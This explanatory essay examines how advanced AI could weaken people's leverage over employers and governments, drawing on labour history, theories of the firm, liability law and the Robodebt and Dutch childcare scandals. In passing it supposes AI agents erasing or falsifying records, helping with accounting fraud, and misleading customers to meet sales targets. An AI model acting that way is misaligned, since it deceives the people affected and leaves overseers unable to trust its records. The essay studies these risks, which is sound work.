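# Human rights and civic participation when advanced AI reorganises companies and states

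## What gives ordinary people influence over companies and governments today?

Companies and governments depend on the work, money and obedience of large numbers of people. A car maker needs assemblers and buyers, and a state needs taxpayers, clerks, police officers and, in wartime, soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence beyond what they get from votes and courts. Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work, could reduce that influence by doing much of the work that companies and states now need people to do. The effect on human rights and democracy depends a good deal on where people's influence comes from now.

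Human rights are claims that every person has simply by being a person, such as claims to a fair trial, free speech, schooling and freedom from torture. They mainly bind states, which must not violate them, must stop others from violating them, and must provide the courts and services they depend on. They affect companies mostly indirectly, through the laws that states pass. Civic participation covers the ways people take part in public decisions, including voting, standing for office, protesting, forming associations and responding to government consultations. Much of this participation is itself protected by human rights.

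A person has these rights whether or not anyone needs her. But people have often won and kept these rights by being needed, so a technology that could make many people unnecessary is a human rights problem as well as an economic one.

### Formal powers and leverage

Formal powers are those that rules assign to people, and the main one is the vote. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) define democracy as a system in which the people hold political power, and say that people in modern liberal democracies exercise it mainly by electing representatives. Courts let a single person challenge a ministry or an employer. Consumer choice is also a formal power, since customers in an open market may take their money elsewhere without asking anyone.

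Leverage is the power people have over an institution because it needs something they can withhold. A nurse has one vote among millions every few years, but her hospital's managers know they depend on her work from day to day.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates explicit influence, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit influence people have because institutions rely on their labour and thinking. It argues that people underrate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper counts strikes and boycotts as explicit because people undertake them on purpose. But a strike has force only if someone needs the strikers' work, so it makes more sense to classify strikes as leverage.

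Most leverage works without being used. An employer raises pay because staff might leave, and a finance minister funds schools partly because an unskilled workforce would earn less and pay less tax. Leverage is also less equal than voting power. A power-station engineer has a lot of leverage and a pensioner has very little, though each has one vote. Leverage and legal rights also support each other. Strikers do better where the law protects them, and a court's ruling against a government takes effect only if officials carry it out.

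### What institutions need from people

Labour is the most familiar source of influence. Employers depend heavily on workers, and a workforce that stops together can cost them more than giving way would. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century. In December 1936, workers at General Motors sat down inside the company's plants in Flint, Michigan, and stayed for 44 days. Because they occupied the buildings, the company could not bring in replacements, and the state's governor declined to have the National Guard clear them out. Production collapsed, and in February 1937 General Motors recognised the United Automobile Workers union. The strike would probably have failed if the company had been able to run the lines without the strikers, or if the governor had used the Guard to evict them.

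Being needed gives people leverage only if they are free to refuse, or can organise well enough to refuse anyway. Otherwise, it can be a motive for coercion. Slave owners, for example, depended completely on the people they enslaved. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, by Samuels and Thomson, argues that landowners more broadly have historically repressed farm workers and sustained autocracy because they depended on farm labour and wanted to keep control of it.

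Taxes work differently, because the law compels people to pay and refusal is a crime or close to one. But no state has enough bailiffs to collect from everyone by force. Tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and if compliance fails on a large scale, arrests can't restore it. This happened after Margaret Thatcher's government replaced local property taxes with the poll tax, a flat charge per adult, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. Millions of people did not pay, and councils swamped the magistrates' courts with cases against them. In 1991 her successor's government announced that it would scrap the tax. Taxes also have a slower and probably more important effect. A government that relies on taxes from wages and household spending loses money when its people are sick, idle or badly taught, so it has a financial reason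 to look after them.

Customers influence companies through their spending. US consumer spending is steady at around 70% of output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and a firm that loses many customers at once is quickly in trouble. In December 1955, the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, began a boycott of its segregated buses that lasted more than a year. The bus company lost much of its income, but the city still refused to desegregate, and the buses changed only after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling in a separate lawsuit. It is fairly typical for a boycott to hurt a company and for a formal power, in this case the courts, to change the law. Unlike the other forms of leverage, spending depends on wages, since most people have money to withhold only because somebody pays them to work. If they lost their wages and no other income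 replaced them, they would lose much of this leverage.

Military service gave ordinary men a claim on states that had to fight with mass armies. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in roughly half of the French army's divisions refused to attack again. The new commander, Philippe Pétain, had some of them shot, but also called off large offensives and gave the troops more leave and better food. Over a longer span, states made political concessions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why elites share power, reports that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and that leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights at the same time. Citizens also asked for the vote in return for the higher taxes that paid for the wars.

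Officials and employees in key positions can exert influence by withholding their cooperation, which takes far fewer people than a strike or a boycott. Laws and orders have no effect until somebody acts on them, and that person can delay, leak or refuse. When right-wing paramilitaries seized Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, senior civil servants would not take his orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and workers across Germany went on general strike. He gave up within days. People in such positions can also refuse to cooperate with a lawful government. Before Kapp took power, army commanders had declined to fire on the paramilitaries in defence of the elected government.

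Employees have some influence over their company because they can refuse to do its work. In 2018 several thousand Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Refusal inside one firm can change what that firm does, but it stops the work only if the customer cannot find another supplier.

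### Was the industrial age unusual?

States are about five thousand years old, and for nearly all of that time small groups ruled them without elections in which most people could vote. Broad democracy is roughly two centuries old, about the same age as industry. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesises that the two are linked. Industrialisation concentrated large numbers of workers in cities and in organisations the economy depended on, which strengthened unions, protests and strikes. Modern states also came to depend on broad tax bases and on citizens' willingness to fight. Together, these changes gave ordinary people unusually many ways to cause disruption by refusing to cooperate. The essay adds that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted.

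That caution is right, because the history can be read in at least two ways. One is that elites gave up power because the public could hurt them. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The other, which von Knebel takes from the political scientist Carles Boix, is that elites gave up power because democracy had become less of a threat to their wealth. As incomes grew more equal, the poor had less reason to demand drastic redistribution, and as wealth moved from land into capital that its owners could take abroad, governments had less scope to tax it heavily. Employers also came to want educated workers, so public schooling began to benefit the rich too, though von Knebel notes that the gains took decades and that any single factory owner would have seen little of them.

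If ordinary people won democracy through their leverage, losing that leverage directly endangers it. If elites accepted democracy because it had come to cost them less, the greater danger is a return of extreme inequality, which would make them fear the voters again. Advanced AI could cause both problems, but they would need different remedies.

von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence. Guns per head measure how well people could fight the army, and a general strike or a crowd outside parliament can frighten a government without a single rifle.

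The spread of tractors is a better objection. Samuels and Thomson argue that landowners dropped their opposition to democracy when machines reduced their need for farm workers, so in that case less dependence on labour went together with more freedom. Their evidence is a correlation across countries, but if they are right, automation does not always work against the public. Many displaced farm workers, however, could move to cities where factories needed them, whereas workers displaced by advanced AI might find no sector that needed them in comparable numbers.

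Two large countries also fit the hypothesis badly. India became a democracy around 1950, when most of its people still worked the land. The Soviet Union industrialised rapidly and depended on its workers, yet crushed their strikes. Industry seems to have made it easier for ordinary people to gain leverage, but did not guarantee it, and some societies have been democratic for other reasons, including conviction. The hypothesis still plausibly explains why so many democracies appeared in the same two centuries, but it does not show that democracy must end once the conditions change.

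### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little supervision. Today's agents do a good deal of skilled computer work, but too unreliably and unevenly to count as advanced AI. The most detailed recent figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed without human help rose from an estimated 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. They managed 79% of assignments to monitor the training of a model but only 25% of those to write the software that runs finished models. These are a company's estimates about its own product, and OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers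 changing which tasks they hand over. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that if a user wants success four times out of five, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting the company's figure upwards, and Google's can handle tasks of about nine minutes. Models still show poor judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pace of AI development is harder to establish. METR also concluded in November that development at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is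 increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. All of these figures concern work at a computer, much of it research on AI itself, so they reveal little about how well AI could drive a bus, police a crowd or run a tax office.

### From organisations to rights to international rules

People lose leverage when managers and ministers reorganise their institutions around AI agents, not merely because the agents improve. They may do this quickly in some places and hardly at all in others. How much leverage people lose depends on which jobs companies and government departments cut, who still has to approve decisions, and whether anyone is still in a position to say no.

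People could keep every formal power they have today, but their votes, lawsuits and petitions could have less effect because companies and governments no longer need people for anything. Kulveit and colleagues call the wider process gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden takeover. Whether this would happen depends on how far the law alone can protect people.

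National law alone may not be able to preserve people's leverage, because states and companies compete across borders. A government that kept people in its offices and army to preserve that leverage would bear the expense, while a rival that automated both might gain an advantage. International rules could in principle remove that disadvantage by holding all governments to the same limits. But the rules would have to cover the internal workings of companies and security services that prefer to keep outsiders out, and someone would have to be able to verify compliance.

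## How could advanced AI change the way companies are organised?

Companies employ some people to do the work and others to coordinate it, and AI agents could take over part of both jobs. Coordination has a large effect relative to its share of the payroll, because its cost limits how large companies grow and determines how many managers they need. If AI made coordination much cheaper, the size and management structure of companies could change, which would change employees' leverage.

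### Why companies exist and why they have layers

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist, since people could in principle buy and sell every piece of work on the market. A furniture maker could hire a different driver for each delivery, but each time she would have to find one, agree a price and perhaps sue him if he damaged the furniture. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Coase answered that companies form where instructing an employee costs less than making another contract. As a company grows, messages get garbled and staff pursue their own interests, and it stops growing when organising one more task inside the company costs as much as buying it from outside.

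The standard explanation for layers of management comes from the economist Luis Garicano, who in 2000 described companies as a way of using expertise sparingly. Workers handle routine problems and pass hard ones up to experts, so the company does not have to train everyone to do everything. At an insurer, a claims handler might settle a broken window herself and send a suspicious fire to a specialist. The specialist can support more handlers if they send her fewer cases or if each case takes her less time. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds on Garicano's model.

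AI could answer the handlers' questions, so that they send fewer cases up, or settle simple claims itself, so that the insurer needs fewer handlers. Someone who knows the subject still has to check its work, because it makes confident-sounding mistakes that others would miss. Xu and colleagues predict that the span of control, the number of subordinates one manager supervises directly, will therefore shrink at first and widen later. If AI takes over routine claims, the insurer employs fewer handlers, but about as many hard cases still reach the specialists. Each specialist can support a larger group only once the AI and the remaining handlers can resolve more of those cases. An insurer that cut its specialists too early would have too few people to catch the AI's errors.

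### The arithmetic of management layers

A small change in the span can have a large effect on the number of managers. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, use a standard formula in which the number of people at level i is the product of the spans at all the levels above it:

e_i = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(i−1)

Here s_1 is the number of people who report to the chief executive, s_2 is the number who report to each of them, and so on. The top level has one person. If everyone in charge of others supervises four people, the company has 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 managers at successive levels, and below them 4,096 line workers, who supervise nobody. The same 4,096 workers need far fewer managers at wider spans:

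| Span of control | Layers of managers | Managers | Managers as a share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 12% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 6% |

Increasing the span from 4 to 16 removes four-fifths of the managers but only a fifth of the total staff, because the line workers are still there. The company shrinks much more if agents replace line workers as well. Suppose agents did the work of 15 out of every 16 line workers and needed no supervision. The remaining 256 workers would need 17 managers at a span of 16, so 273 people would run a company that used to employ 5,461.

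Spans may have an upper limit. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), Microsoft researcher Alex Farach models a manager's time as the limiting factor. Suppose each subordinate takes up 20% of a manager's time with routine matters, such as progress reports, and another 5% with decisions that need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. At 25% each, the manager can supervise four people. If AI removes three-quarters of the routine part, each subordinate takes 10% and the span rises to ten. If AI removes all of it, each subordinate still takes 5%, so the span cannot exceed 20. More generally, if every subordinate needs at least a share f of the manager's time, the maximum span is 1/f. At a span of 20, the company in the table would still need more than 200 managers.

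Farach assumes this minimum and does not measure it. He points to a test by Pan and colleagues in which AI models had to choose between ways of continuing a piece of work. They chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge after much more work. That fits the idea that people are still needed for decisions whose results show up late. But the test used software and research tasks, not management, and training improved the AI models' scores, so the minimum may not last. If companies let AI take the hard decisions too, f falls to zero and Farach's model puts no limit on the span.

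Banerjee and Singh also claim to prove that AI reduces the number of layers a company should have. They assume that once AI makes senior coordination cheaper, the company can drop at least one layer without raising its costs. This assumption is most of what they set out to prove, so the theorem is useful mainly because it makes the assumption explicit. Companies will have to find out for themselves whether a layer is redundant, and some will remove a layer they need.

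### Fewer giant companies or many small ones?

Easier coordination could make companies larger or smaller. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that it could make them larger, because the limits on company growth are mostly human. People communicate slowly, know more than they can explain, and often slack when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to slack. A company with many agents can also use data from their work to improve them, then copy the improvements to every agent it runs. Its costs then fall as it grows, which favours companies that are already large.

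Agents could also make it cheaper for one company to operate in unrelated industries. Hadfield and Koh cite a model Koh developed with Chen and Elliott, in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised companies to a few that operate in almost every industry. They add that a large company does not necessarily have power over prices, and that such power does not necessarily hurt consumers.

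Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict roughly the opposite for much office work. They expect companies to increasingly buy tasks from small specialised suppliers of AI agents, linked by a common technical standard. With that standard, 100 suppliers need only 100 connections, one each, instead of the 4,950 they could need if every supplier had to connect separately to every other. If connecting suppliers becomes that easy, a company has less reason to keep its own legal, marketing or software departments, especially in fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients.

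Both papers start from Coase but disagree about which costs AI will reduce more. Companies should grow if AI mainly makes work easier to coordinate internally, and shrink if it mainly makes contracts between companies easier to find, agree and check. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that AI does both, but argue that the complexity of large organisations will give small ones the advantage. Their argument depends on demanding conditions, since the savings disappear when suppliers' work is so closely connected that someone has to check every part against every other, as in settling payments between banks. They also expect heavy industry and regulated sectors to resist the change, and they accept that the companies supplying AI models and cloud computing could become very large even while their customers fragment. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that sells infrastructure for this kind of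 business, so their forecast calls for some caution.

I don't expect advanced AI to affect company size in the same way across the whole economy, but both larger and smaller companies have drawbacks for employees. If a few large companies dominate, a worker who objects to what her employer does has fewer other employers to move to. If work is spread across hundreds of tiny suppliers, she may have more choice of employer but no colleagues who see the same wrongdoing, and the company that ordered the work may be several contracts away.

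### What companies have done so far

The best evidence on management layers comes from employees' online résumés. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used the résumés of 7 million people to reconstruct the hierarchies of more than 3,100 US public companies, which had ten layers on average. It found that companies became flatter after adopting AI, and that companies facing stronger competition have flatter hierarchies. Competition may therefore explain part of the pattern if it also pushes companies to adopt AI.

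Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, used résumés and job advertisements to measure how much US companies invested in AI. The résumés covered 64% of US employees as of 2018 (Fedyk, 2024, *AI, Firms, and Workers*). As companies invested, the share of junior workers rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. But companies whose workforces were already highly educated invested more, and the paper predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about AI agents.

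Newer evidence points to cuts in junior jobs. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which companies that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by roughly 9–10% within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. Xu and colleagues' model predicts this pattern for the early stage, when AI does routine work and experienced people check it. These findings and the earlier ones may both be right, since they concern different kinds of AI.

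Companies can become flatter without giving their staff less say. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that companies that adopted earlier digital tools for organising shared work hired fewer managers per worker and became more decentralised, apparently because staff needed less supervision. AI agents could also decentralise companies if they give employees better information, or centralise them if they let senior managers monitor everyone directly.

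More recent reports, covering the past two years, are less rigorous. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) describes Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey as cutting management layers, merging departments and deploying agents for routine work. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that about 41% of employees surveyed by the consultancy Korn Ferry said their companies had trimmed management layers in 2025. That figure does not show how many of the cuts were related to AI, and companies often cut managers simply to save money.

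Start-ups give a better idea of how companies built around AI from the beginning are organised. Kim and Koning studied nearly 2,900 start-ups that went through the investment programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, then extended the analysis to tens of thousands of others. Those built around AI had about 25% fewer workers than their peers and similar or higher valuations, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. However, valuations partly reflect expectations about the future, and start-ups have no existing hierarchy to dismantle. Among established companies, investment in AI has so far been accompanied by growth in both employment and sales, according to Banerjee and Singh's summary of Babina, Fedyk and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. Companies have begun to change how they are organised, but the evidence does not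 yet show large established companies running with a small fraction of their former staff.

### Objecting, bargaining and reporting wrongdoing

Employers spend money on supervision because employees have some freedom in how they do their jobs. An employee can use that freedom to slack off, but also to refuse an unlawful order or warn a customer. If a company replaces her with AI agents that reliably follow instructions, it saves on supervision but also loses someone who might have refused such an order.

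Human employees can expose fraud by executives, but they may also help carry it out, even when they know it is wrong. Executives at the American telecoms company WorldCom inflated profits for a long time by having accounting staff record ordinary expenses as investments. Two of the accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, considered resigning over the false entries but stayed and kept making them. In 2002 an internal audit team under Cynthia Cooper found the entries and reported them to the board's audit committee, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Vinson later testified against the chief executive.

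A finance chief who wanted to falsify the accounts could use obedient AI agents and would not have to persuade reluctant accountants to stay. Developers could train agents to refuse to make false entries, which might work better than relying on frightened accountants because the refusal would apply at every company using the model. But a dishonest company could look for a more compliant model, or divide the task so that no single agent had enough information to detect the fraud. Agents could also leave more detailed records than people do. Those records help only if outsiders can get them, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify records unless someone builds reliable record-keeping systems.

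Whistleblower laws would protect fewer people if AI did work that employees do now. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after WorldCom's collapse, bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud, and a 2019 EU directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. These laws help people who have seen wrongdoing and are afraid to report it, but they can't help expose wrongdoing that no person saw.

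Replacing many employees with copies of one agent also removes the variety that helps people notice mistakes. If 500 clerks apply an unfair rule to customers, a few will probably come across a case that bothers them and raise it with a manager, whereas 500 copies of the same agent may make the same error every time. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that if many companies across the economy use identical agents, the agents' mistakes could add up instead of cancelling out.

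The effect on employees' bargaining power depends on who remains. In the example above, a strike by 256 line workers would do the company little harm if its agents could carry on without them. But if the 17 managers had to approve every important action, they could stop the company more easily than thousands of workers could, and they would find it much easier to organise. The company would have good reason to pay them well and keep them loyal. Employees' leverage might then survive only among a few people with little reason to use it for former colleagues or the public. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven had influence partly because there were thousands of them and they were hard to replace. Some leverage would also pass to the company's AI supplier, which could threaten to cut off its service. This analysis does not cover how unions might respond, since they can organise across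 companies.

### Who is legally responsible for an AI system's decisions?

A company is a legal person, but it has traditionally acted through human beings, and the law has rules for when their acts count as the company's. For ordinary civil claims, courts can often extend these rules to AI fairly easily. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

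Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies an AI system and another uses it. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers turned him down, sued the software company Workday over its tools for screening job applicants. In 2024 a US federal judge let his discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, without deciding whether the software discriminated. If work moves to chains of small suppliers, as Klein and Wieczorek expect, victims will more often have to work out which of several companies to sue.

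Criminal law has a more serious gap, because many offences require intent or knowledge. US federal courts can hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee committed in the course of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the people at the top of the company, though in 2023 Parliament extended this to senior managers for economic crimes. Both approaches depend on a human having the relevant state of mind. If an AI agent misleads customers in pursuit of a sales target and no manager knew, prosecutors may struggle to prove an offence that requires dishonesty. Managers would then have a reason to avoid finding out what their agents do. Legislators can avoid the problem by creating offences that do not require intent, as they already have for many kinds of pollution, or by punishing companies that fail to prevent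 the harm.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two broader solutions. Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for what it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for things they could not foresee or control, and an agent given an instruction as general as "go make $1 million" could do many things nobody foresaw. The other solution is to make agents legal persons that can be sued and that hold their own assets, which courts could seize. This could make it easier for companies to avoid paying victims, because they could give risky agents few assets, as some do now with subsidiaries.

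Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that corporate law lets companies use AI on a large scale without making clear who is responsible when AI effectively makes the decisions. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, without giving them personhood. They are right that responsibility is unclear, but the Air Canada case suggests caution about their proposal, because a company can more easily blame an AI system if the law describes it as an actor.

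Liability also affects how many people companies keep. In Banerjee and Singh's model, a company replaces an employee with an AI agent only when the agent costs less after counting the risk of errors, legal penalties and damage to the company's reputation. An agent that costs £20,000 a year will not replace a clerk who costs £60,000 if the company puts the agent's extra risk at more than £40,000. Strict liability for AI decisions could therefore preserve some human jobs, and the leverage they give workers, without requiring companies to employ people.

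A rule that a person must approve each decision protects others only if that person has the time, information and authority to say no. Someone who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, so she may take the blame for decisions she had no real chance to examine. Companies may also come to see her as a source of errors. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI working alone did better than people working with AI.

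Courts and regulators also need to know what happened inside the company. Hadfield and Koh point out that regulators can test a finished car or drug without knowing everything about how its manufacturer works, but cannot properly assess the most advanced AI models without access to the data and training methods that developers keep secret. Governments already inspect drug factories and demand companies' tax records, but with AI they have not yet decided what they want companies to do, and so what information they are entitled to see. Even with a right of access, inspectors would often depend on employees to tell them where to look.

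## How could advanced AI change the way governments work?

If a government replaces officials with software, people need more protection from the software's mistakes than a company's customers do. A customer can usually switch to another shop, but a taxpayer can't choose a different tax office, and governments can fine people, stop their income and lock them up. But AI could also help governments run courts, pay pensions and answer letters, and people's rights depend on these services.

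### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where a strong state faces a strong society. The state must be able to enforce laws and provide services, and people must be able to organise and resist well enough to keep it in check. Acemoglu and Robinson call the space where the two are in balance the "narrow corridor". A country leaves the corridor when the state overpowers society, which they call a "despotic Leviathan", or when the state is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, which they call an "absent Leviathan". The term "Leviathan" comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for the all-powerful state.

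*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to advanced AI. It argues that the corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and that a new technology can upset the balance between them.

AI could make the state too strong by making it cheap to watch people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. Police today mostly look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, whereas an AI system could watch every camera all the time. A government could then punish every minor offence, which Bullock and colleagues call perfect enforcement. They give the example of Tesla, which had to recall its driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly let them. Bullock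 and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement might have the benefit of exposing bad laws and pushing legislators to change them. That seems likely for laws that annoy most voters, such as those on rolling stops, and less likely for laws that mainly burden an unpopular minority.

AI could also make the state too weak. Companies, criminals and ordinary people could use it to set up financial arrangements too complex for tax inspectors to follow, or to create convincing false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate more activity than officials can check. If people outside government adopt capable AI much faster than officials do, the state could lose the ability to enforce its laws.

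The corridor is a useful picture, but nobody can measure its width or a country's distance from the edge. It also treats state strength as a single quantity, when a government could easily be too strong for some people and too weak for others. For example, a government might use one company's AI to monitor every benefit claimant and be unable to regulate that company because it can't function without the AI. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) warn in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that agents could give a handful of companies unprecedented leverage over the state.

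### What official discretion does for citizens

Bullock and colleagues examine how AI could change individual decisions, the structure of agencies and the democratic process. Individual decisions depend on discretion, an official's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. For example, a benefits officer might accept a late form from a man who spent the month in hospital, even though the rule doesn't mention hospital stays. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they rely on officials to notice when a rule gives an absurd result.

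Officials can use discretion to favour their friends or punish people they dislike, and two honest officials may decide identical claims differently. Software that applies one rule to everybody makes decisions more predictable and harder to influence with bribes. But a claimant in hospital can lose his benefit if the software's designers did not anticipate his situation.

Bullock and colleagues describe earlier research that recommended letting software act alone only where decisions are clear, simple and repetitive, and otherwise using it to sort information or advise officials. They expect advanced AI to remove that limit, because it could take account of unusual circumstances as well as a person could. Their example is US software that automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It targets them partly because their tax returns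 are simple enough for fixed rules to check. Black single mothers have borne a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and also check the complicated returns of the rich, though whether a tax office would use it that way is a political question.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the scheme treated them as having under-reported their earnings.

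Averaging yearly income across fortnights works for people with steady wages and fails for almost everyone else. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the software attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, and she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, since many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work.

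The scheme also made people prove that they did not owe money. The department asked the woman to explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If she failed, it declared that she owed a debt, and it could then take money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

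In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, cleared the scheme in April 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues as they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

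The government stopped raising Robodebt debts from averages alone in November 2019, only after its Solicitor-General had advised in September that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. It later cancelled the debts and refunded the money. It paid A$112 million in a first settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

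### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud over more than ten years (DutchNews, 2024). The office paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past claims to score new ones for risk, and officials examined the claims with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether a parent was a Dutch citizen, and it did not show officials why a claim had scored highly.

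This algorithm only partly explains the false accusations, although NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes them to it. In many cases officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of every family that used it. The tax office also read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the fees could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, and DutchNews reports that the court later apologised to the victims.

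Journalists exposed the scandal in 2018, and a few members of parliament kept pressing ministers for documents. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax office, the courts and parliament itself in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Bill Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with his own country, where no minister had lost their job over Robodebt. But the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office, and his party came first in the general election two months after the government resigned. Elections are a weak remedy for people a government has wronged if they are a small part of the electorate.

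The number of victims is uncertain. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 had passed a first check that entitled them to €30,000. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a Dutch newspaper's report that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims. The tax office had made it very hard for innocent parents to keep their benefits. The finance ministry then seems to have made it fairly easy to get compensation, and under both policies officials avoided the slow work of establishing what had happened in each family.

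Robodebt did simple arithmetic, and the Dutch model was far cruder than today's AI systems, so neither case shows how often advanced AI would make mistakes. Such a system would probably detect that a woman had worked for only half the year. But better software would not have changed the Dutch tax office's reading of the law, or made Australian officials tell the Ombudsman the truth. A department determined to collect the money could use advanced AI to write a persuasive answer to every objection.

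### From the official's desk to the central system

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed public agencies. In a street-level agency, officials meet applicants and decide their cases. In a screen-level agency, they enter details into a program that guides the decision. In a system-level agency, software decides the ordinary cases, and the remaining staff mostly design the system or handle complaints. The designers then hold most of the discretion, so whoever chose averaging for Robodebt in effect decided hundreds of thousands of cases at once.

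Until now, this structure has suited agencies with simple rules, such as those that issue parking fines. Bullock and colleagues expect advanced AI to extend it to work that needs judgment. They suggest two ways to organise such an agency. It could run a single system that copies itself as needed and shares information among the copies. Or it could keep separate offices with separate duties, as in the sociologist Max Weber's classic account of bureaucracy, and put AI agents in the posts.

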